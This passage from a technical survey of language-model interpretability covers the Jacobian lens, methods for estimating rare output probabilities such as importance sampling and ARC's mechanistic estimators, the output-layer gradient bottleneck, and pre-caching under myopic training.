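Ostrow and colleagues start from the fact that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the individual Jacobians being averaged. For example, if the Jacobian is diag(1, 1) in half of all contexts and diag(1, −1) in the other half, each matrix preserves the length of every vector, but their average, diag(1, 0), erases the second coordinate. In four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the singular values of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of the 768 individual Jacobians used to compute it.

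The average therefore acts as a filter, and the theory describes what passes through. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from a state in context c to the final state τ positions later. For a direction v of length 1, define three quantities:

- a is the average length of K(c, τ)v, the size of the effect.
- ρ_τ is the length that remains after averaging the effect over later positions within each context, as a fraction of a. It is 1 if the effect is steady from position to position.
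- ρ_c is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging over contexts as well. It is 1 if all contexts produce the effect in the same direction.

Multiplying the three gives the length of Jv, because the intermediate averages cancel. The largest singular value of the lens is therefore

σ₁ = max ρ_c ρ_τ a

where the maximum is over all directions v. Later singular directions maximise the same product among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The following made-up example has two contexts and two later positions, with all effects along one output direction.

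| Direction | Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes with position | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes with context | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third direction has twice the effect of the first in every individual case, and the lens misses it completely.

The formula holds for any collection of matrices, so experiments are needed only to test whether trained models have directions that score well on all three quantities. Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses from the middle block to the last block of the four models, using 512 Wikipedia articles, and measured the top 50 directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three quantities tended to decline from the first direction to the fiftieth, and the lens directions were consistently more coherent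 than random ones. Directions from three other methods, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, showed much less order. The principal components still had large effects, which in Qwen3-14B matched those of the lens directions from about the fifth onwards.

None of the three quantities depends on how much hidden states vary along v, so a direction that dominates the lens can account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variance. The small share that Gurnee and colleagues measured is consistent with the theory but not predicted by it.

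#### Predictions on hidden Markov data

The sharper tests use a source whose correct beliefs are known. Three hidden variables move around rings of states. At each step, a variable continues its usual motion with probability λ and otherwise jumps to a random state. A token reveals all three states with probability ε and is blank the rest of the time, so a good predictor has to keep track of them. For the ideal belief update, leaving out a small random drift, the weight of a variable in the lens is proportional to

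λr / |1 − r e^{iθ}|, with r = λ(1 − ε)

where θ is the angle the variable turns through at each step. With λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, a variable that stays put has a weight of 2.31. One that moves to the opposite side of the ring at every step has a weight of only 0.38, because its effects at successive positions largely cancel.

Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on such data and checked whether the lens ranked the variables as predicted. With persistences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the ranking matched the prediction in every run. With three rotation speeds, it matched in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. They also predicted the persistence at which two variables should swap places in the ranking. This prediction was exact for the ideal update and off by up to 0.07 for the transformers.

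The third quantity matched the prediction less closely. An extra symbol indicated whether the model should read a variable's state as shown or flipped, which should make the variable's effects cancel across contexts. The order was again as predicted, but in the transformers ρ_c stayed well above zero for a variable whose effects should have cancelled completely. Some lens directions also matched other things, such as whether the current token was blank.

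These tests support the theory's account of which directions the average preserves. They are less direct evidence about the J-space, because a token's lens vector is a mixture of singular directions, weighted by their singular values and by how well each one's output matches w_y. The J-space also allows only combinations of a few of these vectors with positive weights, a restriction the theory does not cover.

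The theory also suggests variants of the lens. Multiplying the Jacobian at lag τ by e^{−iωτ} before averaging emphasises effects that rotate at rate ω instead of steady ones. This picked out the faster variables in the hidden Markov data, and Ostrow and colleagues suggest it might isolate syntax in language.

Real hidden states occupy only part of the available space, but a Jacobian also includes derivatives in directions that lead out of that part. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) shows that if no single direction is tangent to the occupied region at almost every point, one could add any matrix to J_ℓ by changing the network's behaviour outside the region, without changing its behaviour on real hidden states. Outputs on real text therefore don't determine the lens. Trained networks may not behave so arbitrarily outside the region, but confirming a lens direction still requires an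 intervention.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million) found that the Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens. The first measure was the rank each lens gave to the model's own top next-token prediction, over 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. At the remaining layer, it did better by one rank, with the two medians at 220 and 221. Building the lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 made no difference.

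This measure penalizes the Jacobian lens for doing what it is meant to do, such as displaying "spider" when the next token is "8". Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness in Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching the next-token distribution through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect".

A second measure, which is harder to dismiss, used the tokens that came one to five positions later. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens gave these tokens log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, which means probabilities thousands of times smaller. In the larger model, the gap grew with distance, although a lens averaged over later positions might have been expected to do better at longer distances. Even so, the words a state makes more likely are not necessarily the words that follow, and neither lens was trained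 to give accurate probabilities.

A direct test would repeat Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, looking for known intermediate concepts and swapping them. Their Jacobian lens recovered such concepts better than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts, and removing its directions changed the output about twice as much on the two-step questions. GPT-2 may be too small to answer enough two-step questions for this test, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the original findings with a lens built from only 25 prompts, which suggests that the method is not specific to Claude.

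### One input or many

Other researchers linearise the network for one input at a time. Golden (2025) finds a matrix for each token in the prompt, and together these matrices turn the token vectors into the model's output almost exactly. This works because many nonlinear operations multiply a vector by factors that depend on the input, such as the weights that attention gives to earlier positions. Calculating these factors for a particular prompt and then treating them as constants leaves a linear computation. Golden applied the method to models including Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B.

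The function f(x) = x² shows how a frozen map differs from a Jacobian. If we write it as x times x and freeze one factor at x = 3, we get the map 3x, which gives the correct value of 9 at x = 3 but 12 instead of 16 at x = 4. The derivative at x = 3 is 6, which predicts a closer value of 9 + 6 = 15 at x = 4. But multiplying the derivative by x gives 18 at x = 3, twice the true value. A frozen map thus reproduces the output at a point, while a Jacobian predicts how the output responds to a small change. For the same reason, J_ℓh_ℓ need not be close to the final hidden state, even before any averaging.

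Golden's matrices can help explain one output because they divide it exactly among the prompt's tokens. But each prompt needs new matrices, and a direction may have different effects in different sets. The Jacobian lens has a single matrix per layer for all prompts, so "spider" has the same vector wherever it appears, and researchers can search thousands of transcripts for it. However, the lens is not exact for any prompt, and it can miss a concept entirely if the concept's effects change with context.

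Hernandez and colleagues had earlier averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples of one relation, such as the instrument a musician plays. The resulting map took "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Such a map works for many musicians, but only for that relation.

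## Estimating output probabilities from a model's internals

Lenses and swaps test an account of a network's internals on prompts that a researcher chose. A stricter test uses the account to estimate how often the model's top next token is a particular token t across a whole distribution of input texts. Running the model on many texts drawn at random from that distribution also gives an estimate, so the account passes only if its estimate is more accurate for the same amount of computation.

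The comparison is clearest for rare outputs. These outputs also matter in practice, because a widely used model may receive far more inputs than its developers could test, and a change in the inputs can make a rare output common. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this problem.

### Why sampling fails

Suppose t is the top output for one input in a billion. The relative error of an estimate from N random inputs is typically about 1/√(Np), where p is the true probability, so an error of 10% takes about 10¹¹ runs. Wu and Hilton allowed each method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many runs, the chance of seeing t at all is about 1 in 15,000, so the estimate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻²⁰. If t does appear, the estimate is at least 15,000 times too high.

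### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which t is common, and then corrects for the change. If P is the original distribution, an input x that produces t counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1.

Wu and Hilton use gradients to choose Q. Their simpler method uses the gradient of t's logit to score each possible token at each position. The score s estimates how much that token would raise the logit. They multiply the token's original probability by exp(s/T), where T is a tuning constant, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. They then draw new inputs, recompute the scores and repeat.

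For example, suppose t appears only when three particular tokens occupy three positions, each independently with probability 0.001. If each token's score is 5 higher than its rivals' and T is 1, each token's probability rises to about 0.129. All three then occur together in about one of every 462 draws, or 142 times in 65,536. Each of these draws is weighted by (0.001/0.129)³, about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the average over all draws is 10⁻⁹, with a typical error of 8%.

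This method still chooses each token independently, so it can miss cases where t depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. Wu and Hilton's other method makes Q(x) proportional to P(x)·exp((logit of t) / T), which depends on the whole input. Q can't be sampled directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose each replacement and an acceptance rule to keep the walk consistent with Q.

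Both methods have to find inputs that produce t. If a second, unrelated kind of input also produces t but Q rarely samples that kind, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to logits or final hidden states from ordinary inputs and calculates the probability of t from the distribution's tail. It doesn't need to find an input that produces t.

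The simplest version records how far t's logit falls below the highest logit and treats this gap as Gaussian. If the gap averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to fall six standard deviations below its average for t to have the highest logit, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation. But if the standard deviation were 2.2, the probability would be 25 times larger, and none of those runs comes close enough to the tail to check that it is Gaussian.

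The more sophisticated version works with the final hidden state h. Wu and Hilton rescale the space so that the coordinates of h are uncorrelated over the sampled inputs, and split each state into a part a along one direction and a remainder b. They then treat a and b as independent and combine every a with every b, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these for which the output layer ranks t first. (For any given b, the values of a that work form a single interval, so a program can count them by sorting instead of checking every pair.)

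Suppose t needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs in one input in 30,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs should contain about two of each, probably in different inputs. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about four produce t, so the estimate is 0.93 × 10⁻⁹. The true value is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. If a alone decided the output, pairing would not help. Wu and Hilton therefore choose the direction that leads from the average state to the nearest point where t becomes the output, hoping that a will account for about half of the effect.

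### How the methods ranked

The test models were transformers with one, two and four layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, and English and Spanish words, all with tokens drawn independently. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured over 2³² runs. At the bottom of that range, a target token appears only about four times in 2³² runs, so the measured probability may itself be off by half.

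They scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives average scores over the eight distributions. The first row uses the best single guess for all target tokens as a substitute for ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
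|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined hidden states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling scored best on average, though on Spanish text in the four-layer model the recombined states beat the random walk (1.77 against 2.19). The best average for that model was 1.48, which is what an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would score. These scores also overstate how accurate every method would be in practice. Wu and Hilton first corrected the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens, and someone estimating an unknown risk would not have those probabilities.

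Giving the recombination method many more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, and it was always less accurate than importance sampling. The remaining error therefore comes from the assumption that a and b are independent. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and a theory of the hidden states would have to describe this dependence.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because search can fail completely. If a model computed the cryptographic hash SHA-256, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would immediately give a good estimate of that output's probability.

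### Better sampling

Several 2026 papers improve the search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps Wu and Hilton's setting and reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest targets, so it estimates their probability as zero. The paper instead splits the event into stages of increasing score and multiplies the conditional probabilities of reaching each stage from the previous one. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine stages that each have a conditional probability of one in ten, which is easy to measure.

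Other work fixes the prompt and estimates the chance of a rare reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful replies. For most queries, its estimates from 1,000 samples match those from 10,000 ordinary samples, though 10,000 ordinary samples are of little use for checking estimates of much rarer events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but periodically shifts samples towards unfinished replies that seem likely to lead to the event, based on the model's internal representations. It reports more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks with both small and large models.

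With proper weights, a poor signal from the internals makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it. By contrast, a method that relies on a wrong assumption about the tail gives a wrong answer however many samples one takes. Because this approach can work with an imperfect signal, its success shows only that the hidden states contain some useful information.

### Estimates without running the network

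The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate output probabilities without sampling the model's behaviour. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for any architecture there is a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time, given an explanation of the network about as long as its list of weights. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. The working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an analysis of the weights predicts an average output of 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for all the others until it had a structural reason to change it.

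The clearest success is for feed-forward networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes a method that propagates a description of the whole input distribution through the network, layer by layer. For example, suppose a neuron adds two independent standard normal inputs with weights 1.2 and 1.6 and replaces negative results with zero. The sum has a standard deviation of 2, so the neuron's average output can be calculated without sampling as 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. In later layers the sums are only roughly Gaussian, so the method also tracks cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are the mean and covariance, and the higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian.

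The paper proves that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach a small enough target error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments at width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. On rare events in four-layer networks, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and kept its relative error below 30% for probabilities near two in a million, where that many samples would usually give an estimate of zero.

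In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimator as training changes the weights, and Hilton expects it to be much harder. Training can create structure that makes high-order cumulants large, so the estimator can no longer safely ignore them. ARC has partial results for networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to several other problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but these have no learned parameters either. As of June 2026, according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure.

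### Proofs of performance

The compact proofs approach produces guaranteed bounds instead of estimates, which can be wrong without warning. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers turn an explanation of a network into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The explanation is good if the program is fast and the bound is close to the true accuracy.

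Gross and colleagues took this approach with their transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, which have a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. They judged how faithful each explanation was by how tight a bound it gave. In 2024, a team led by Wilson Wu did the same for networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks had not given a useful bound.

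Gross and colleagues identify leftover error with no pattern as the main obstacle. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small terms, each of which can shift a logit by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are effectively random, the total shift is typically about 1, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total shift of 10. If the right answer's logit leads by 3, the network is nearly always correct, but the proof can't guarantee a correct answer. A loose bound can therefore mean that the explanation is missing a mechanism, or only that many harmless errors add up in the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for typical-case estimates instead, which are close to what ARC is trying to build.

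### When an explanation is complete

ARC argues that if an estimator based on an explanation does worse than sampling, the explanation must have missed some structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time according to a simple analysis, but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference, which is too large to be an accident of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated cases. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and a good explanation would include this. Or perhaps only ten bits matter, and the 49% is an accident of 1,024 cases. A good explanation would then identify the ten bits, and the estimator could check the cases directly. The argument depends on the matching sampling principle, which is unproved. If the principle is false, the estimator might do worse than sampling even with a complete explanation.

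A method that beats random sampling at estimating a network's average output provides only limited evidence of understanding the network. In a public contest that ARC ran with AIcrowd in 2026, entrants estimated the average outputs of random networks within a fixed compute budget. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that used no knowledge of any particular network's structure. It ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs and scored 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference.

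ARC had hoped that a stricter standard might replace the missing definition of "mechanistic". The squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of its errors over all N is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does better, by enough to keep the sum of its errors finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, but they are now less hopeful of finding a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic".

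ARC uses a different standard for full understanding, surprise accounting. It counts the bits of surprise that remain in the network's accuracy given the explanation, plus the bits of surprise in any results the explanation relies on. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC considers this standard harder to meet than matching sampling, but would regard even matching sampling as a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

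## How the loss gradient reaches the hidden states

Hilton's missing inductive step would follow a network through training, where the gradient of the loss is used to update the weights. At each position, that gradient starts as V numbers, one per logit, and the output layer turns them into D numbers before any other layer receives them. Godey and Artzi call this a gradient bottleneck and argue that it slows training. Below the output layer, the gradient also travels through attention to earlier positions, which is one way a hidden state can come to hold information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

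### From V numbers to D

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is

g = p − e_c

where p is the model's list of probabilities, and e_c is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives ∂L/∂h = Wᵀg, the gradient at h.

A small change δ in h changes the logits by Wδ. These changes span only a D-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional logit space, so g splits into a part g∥ in that subspace and a part g⊥ perpendicular to it. Wᵀg⊥ is zero, so g⊥ has no effect on the gradient at h.

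In the toy model, with B as the next token, the two parts are

g = (0.84, −0.89, 0.04) = (0.66, −0.89, −0.33) + (0.19, 0, 0.37)

Training moves the logits against the gradient. A step against g would lower C's logit slightly, while a step against g∥ raises it, as the earlier step on h did.

Across many contexts, the mismatch is a difference in rank. The logit table has rank at most D both before and after an update, so the change between them has rank at most 2D, whichever optimiser made the update. The table of logit gradients, with one row per context, usually has a much higher rank. Godey and Artzi prove that if k different tokens each appear in the data as the only continuation of some context, the gradient table has rank at least k, or V − 1 if k equals V.

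The proof uses only those k contexts and k tokens. In each row, the entry for the token that came next is its probability minus 1, and the other entries are positive probabilities. If k is less than V, those other entries add up to less than the absolute value of the negative entry. A square matrix in which a different column dominates each row in this way has full rank.

In web text, nearly every context is unique and a batch of ordinary size contains most of the vocabulary, so k should be large. For Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the gradient, but 99.9% required up to 30,000 in a batch of 500,000 tokens.

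Godey and Artzi report in *Gradient Bottleneck*, the notes to a set of models they released, that g⊥ has 95% to 99% of the length of g in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They also report a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 between g and g∥, the part that survives. Both figures describe the same right triangle, with g as the hypotenuse and g⊥ and g∥ as the other two sides, so the percentages for the two parts do not add up to 100. If g⊥ has 95% of the length of g, then g∥ has 31%, and if g⊥ has 99%, then g∥ has 14%.

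A random matrix of the same shape would preserve about as much of the gradient as W does. On average, a random D-dimensional space captures a share D/V of a vector's squared length. With a width of 576 and 49,152 tokens, that share is 1.2%, so the part of the vector outside the space has 99.4% of the original length. Godey and Artzi measured a loss of over 99% in a model of about this shape. So W does not learn to preserve the strongest directions of the gradient. The percentage lost mostly depends on the ratio of D to V, which makes it a poor measure of how well a particular model is learning. In OLMo-2-1B, it barely changed over all of training.

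### Lost length and lost signal

To first order, a change δ in h changes the loss by g·(Wδ), which equals (Wᵀg)·δ. The D entries of Wᵀg therefore determine the first-order effect of any small change in h. With W fixed, no change to h can move the logits in the direction of g⊥. The layers below can affect this position's loss only through h, so Wᵀg gives them the complete gradient for that loss.

Godey and Artzi tried to measure this effect by changing the logits of trained models directly. They moved the logits either along the logit gradient or in the direction that a gradient step on h would produce, with the same total change in each case. The loss on the batch fell far more with the step along the logit gradient. The gap was smaller for wider models, and two Pythia models of equal width but different size gave the same curve. However, a step along the logit gradient adjusts each context's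 logits separately, in favour of whichever token came next in that batch. A model of width D usually cannot take such a step, and the test does not show that the step would help on new text.

Length in logit space is a doubtful measure of an update's size. An update that adds the same vector to every row of W changes no probabilities, but it can have any size by the usual measures. In *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head*, Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2026) instead use the largest change in the log-odds between any two tokens. For hidden states up to a given length, this is proportional to the greatest distance between two rows of the update. Even this measure, which ignores updates that add the same vector to every row, can be a poor guide to how much a step contributes to learning. When they trained W with a method based on it, the final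 steps were 45 to 60 times smaller than with a standard optimiser, but the loss was only 0.006 to 0.015 higher.

The part of the logit gradient g that does not reach h, g⊥, still trains W, because the gradient of W is ghᵀ, which uses all of g. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Anand Murugan removed g⊥ from the updates to W in a small byte-level model and left the gradient at h intact. The loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, the largest increase from any intervention on that model. Updates to W also change which directions of the logit gradient reach h at later steps. Somasundaram and colleagues prove that, for a fixed logit gradient, an update to W changes the gradient at h by at most (1 − p_c) times the greatest distance between any two rows of the update, where p_c is the probability of the correct token. The change is therefore small where the model already predicts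 that token with high probability.

None of this proves that the compression is harmless. Training can be slow even when the gradient is exact at every step, and a different output layer might speed it up. Testing this would require training runs.

### What the training runs add

Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens. Each model had six layers and a width of 4,096. The models differed only in the maximum rank of W, which the researchers set between 32 and 4,096 by writing W as a product of two thinner matrices. The full-rank model reached a given loss up to 16 times faster than the rank-32 model. The table gives final results for five of the eight models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, measured here on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

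| Rank of W | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% | 407 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 73 |
| 512 | 49.2% | 43 |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 38 |
| 4,096 | 50.8% | 37 |

These runs show a real drop in performance, which the norm measurement could not. The drop is large at low ranks and small above 1,024. The runs combine a limit on the gradient with a limit on the predictions, because a rank-32 output matrix can set only 32 independent log-ratios and the loss depends on the whole distribution. The notes say that "any performance gap is attributable to the gradient bottleneck alone" because the layers below are equally expressive in all eight models, but the output layers are not equally expressive.

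Murugan separated the two. In one condition, the model computed its logits with the full W and updated W as usual, but the gradient sent to h passed through a lower-rank approximation of W, rescaled to its normal size. In the other, W itself had low rank, as in the 2-billion-parameter runs. The table gives the average increase in loss over ordinary training, across five random seeds.

| Model | Rank | Only the gradient at h restricted | W itself restricted |
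|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Subword, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting the gradient alone causes only about a third to two thirds of the harm that restricting W does. If the same held at scale, a good part of the sixteenfold slowdown would come from the forward pass. But it may not hold, since even Murugan's larger model has only 2.26 million parameters and was trained on only 1.23 million tokens. The experiment also removes directions that normally reach h, so it cannot show whether a model would benefit from receiving g⊥ as well.

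Attempts to provide that extra signal have mostly failed. Murugan tried random, adaptive and learned return paths, and none reliably beat ordinary backpropagation once the learning rates were tuned. Godey and Artzi tried pushing W towards orthogonality, penalising the mismatch between the logit update and the logit gradient, and sending errors back through a fixed random matrix, but all three slowed training.

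#### A language of repeated symbols

One of Godey and Artzi's examples is SpamLang, an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so a model only has to predict the symbol it has just seen. A transformer of width 576 can easily express the solution, which requires only a distinct direction for each symbol. But ordinary transformers learned the task worse as the vocabulary grew, and in a later version of the experiment they reached only 34% accuracy with 512,000 symbols.

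Murugan offers a simpler explanation. At a vocabulary of 131,072, the original training run contained about 300 occurrences of each symbol, but they came in sequences of 64 identical tokens, so the model saw only about five independent sequences per symbol. To test whether this matters, Murugan trained a simple linear model on a fixed, random mapping from each symbol to another. With four sequences per symbol, the model reached the same loss whether the sequences had one token or 64. With 128 occurrences per symbol, it was 100% accurate when each occurrence was its own sequence, and 26.6% accurate when they came in two sequences of 64.

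This is a serious confound, though it may not fully explain the result. Some of Godey and Artzi's SpamLang models used the same vectors for input tokens as for the output layer. A network that passed its input straight through would then predict almost every symbol correctly, even those it had never seen, because a random vector of that length has a far larger inner product with itself than with others. Having few examples per symbol should therefore hinder these models less, but sharing the vectors made no strong difference.

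In another of Murugan's tests, enlarging the byte-level model's output vocabulary from 256 to 4,096 tokens did not raise its loss. But the added tokens were never correct answers, so the model could learn to ignore them, which is not possible with a real vocabulary.

#### A second path for the gradient

Godey and Artzi later built models with a second output head, the copy-paste head. It compares the current hidden state with earlier ones and spreads probability over the earlier positions. Each token receives the total probability of the positions where it occurs, and the model mixes this distribution with the usual softmax. The head scores t positions, where t is the length of the text so far, instead of V tokens, so it compresses the gradient much less.

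These models solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size. That is weak evidence for the bottleneck. A head that copies from the context doesn't have to learn the symbols one by one, so it would succeed even if the ordinary models had failed for lack of examples.

On real text, the new head lowered the loss of a 135-million-parameter model from 2.794 to 2.763. When the researchers blocked the gradient from the new head to the layers below, the loss was 2.786, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared. With the gradient unblocked, the new head also improved predictions for tokens that it did not copy. It brought no gain (0.692 against 0.691) in a byte-level version, where the width (576) exceeds the number of possible outputs (257) and W can therefore pass the whole gradient.

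The results of both tests are consistent with the bottleneck account, but each has another possible explanation. Blocking the gradient also prevents the lower layers from learning representations suited to copying, which would make a new head perform worse even if W lost nothing. Bytes repeat so often that a byte-level model may have less use for a copying mechanism. Each test also used only one random seed.

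### Gradients from later positions

A hidden state below the last layer also gets gradient from the losses at later positions, because attention blocks at those positions use it as input. The final hidden state h is not used at later positions, so it gets gradient only from the loss on its own prediction. This agrees with the finding that a transformer trained on the random-bit source did not keep the full belief state in its last layer.

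*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a hidden state might help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one, even if it is useless at the current one. On the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that help at the current position also happen to help later.

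They introduced myopic training to separate these. The forward pass is unchanged, so later positions can still use earlier hidden states. But the gradient of the loss at one position does not flow back to the hidden states at earlier positions, so training does not optimize those states to be useful later.

They first built a task that needs pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n. With probability p, the target is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is x_n itself. Computing sin(10x_n) at position n doesn't help there, but it means a later position doesn't have to compute ten sines at once. A two-layer transformer learned to do this. Even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten targets uses a given sine, its loss divided by p was 0.096. With myopic training, the figure was 1.10, not much better than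 the 1.26 for always outputting zero.

#### An exact split into three parts

Rofin and colleagues trace the gradient for one hidden state at a time. Let r be the hidden state at position i in some layer, and let L_j be the loss at position j. Write ∇L_j for its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and ∇L_j^sg for the same gradient when the backward pass treats r as a constant. Then:

- direct learning = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^sg
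- pre-caching = Σ (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg), over positions j after i
- circuit sharing = Σ ∇L_j^sg, over all positions j

The terms with "sg" cancel, so the three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. (Losses before position i do not depend on r, so they contribute only to the third part.)

A model with a single weight θ shows what each part contains. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the states θx₁ and θx₂. Its first prediction is θx₁ and its second is θx₁ + θx₂. Let e₁ and e₂ be the rates at which the two losses change with their predictions. For the state at position 1, direct learning contributes e₁x₁, pre-caching contributes e₂x₁ and circuit sharing contributes e₂x₂. The last term does not pass through the state at position 1, but it still changes that state because both positions use the same θ.

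There are therefore two ways a model can learn a feature that does not help predict the next token. The feature may improve predictions at a later position that uses it, or the same weights may compute it at other positions where it is useful.

To measure how much each part of the gradient contributes to a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model, fit a linear probe for the feature, and then repeat the training run with the same random seed and data order. The second run is necessary because the probe's direction is available only after the first has finished. At each step of the second run, they calculate how much each part of the gradient moves the probe's output towards its value in the finished model, and they add up these amounts over the run. The split of each update is exact, but the link between the totals and the final feature is a first-order approximation.

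#### Majority tasks

They first tested the framework by removing parts of the gradient. They used myopic training to remove pre-caching, and separate weights for the first and second halves of each sequence to restrict circuit sharing.

In the Majority task, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from the most frequent of those. In Conditioned Majority, the second half instead uses the tokens that most often came right after A. A natural solution needs two layers. The first marks each position that follows an A, and the second counts the tokens at the marked positions. Neither step helps predict the random half. The table gives the accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten seeds.

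| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate weights for each half | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic, with separate weights | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The myopic models failed on the second task because the mark is useless at the position that has to compute it. Majority needs only one step of attention, so the myopic models could still learn it. Linear probe results were consistent with this explanation. In the random half, the relevant features were weakest in the models with both restrictions, and removing either restriction made the features easier to decode.

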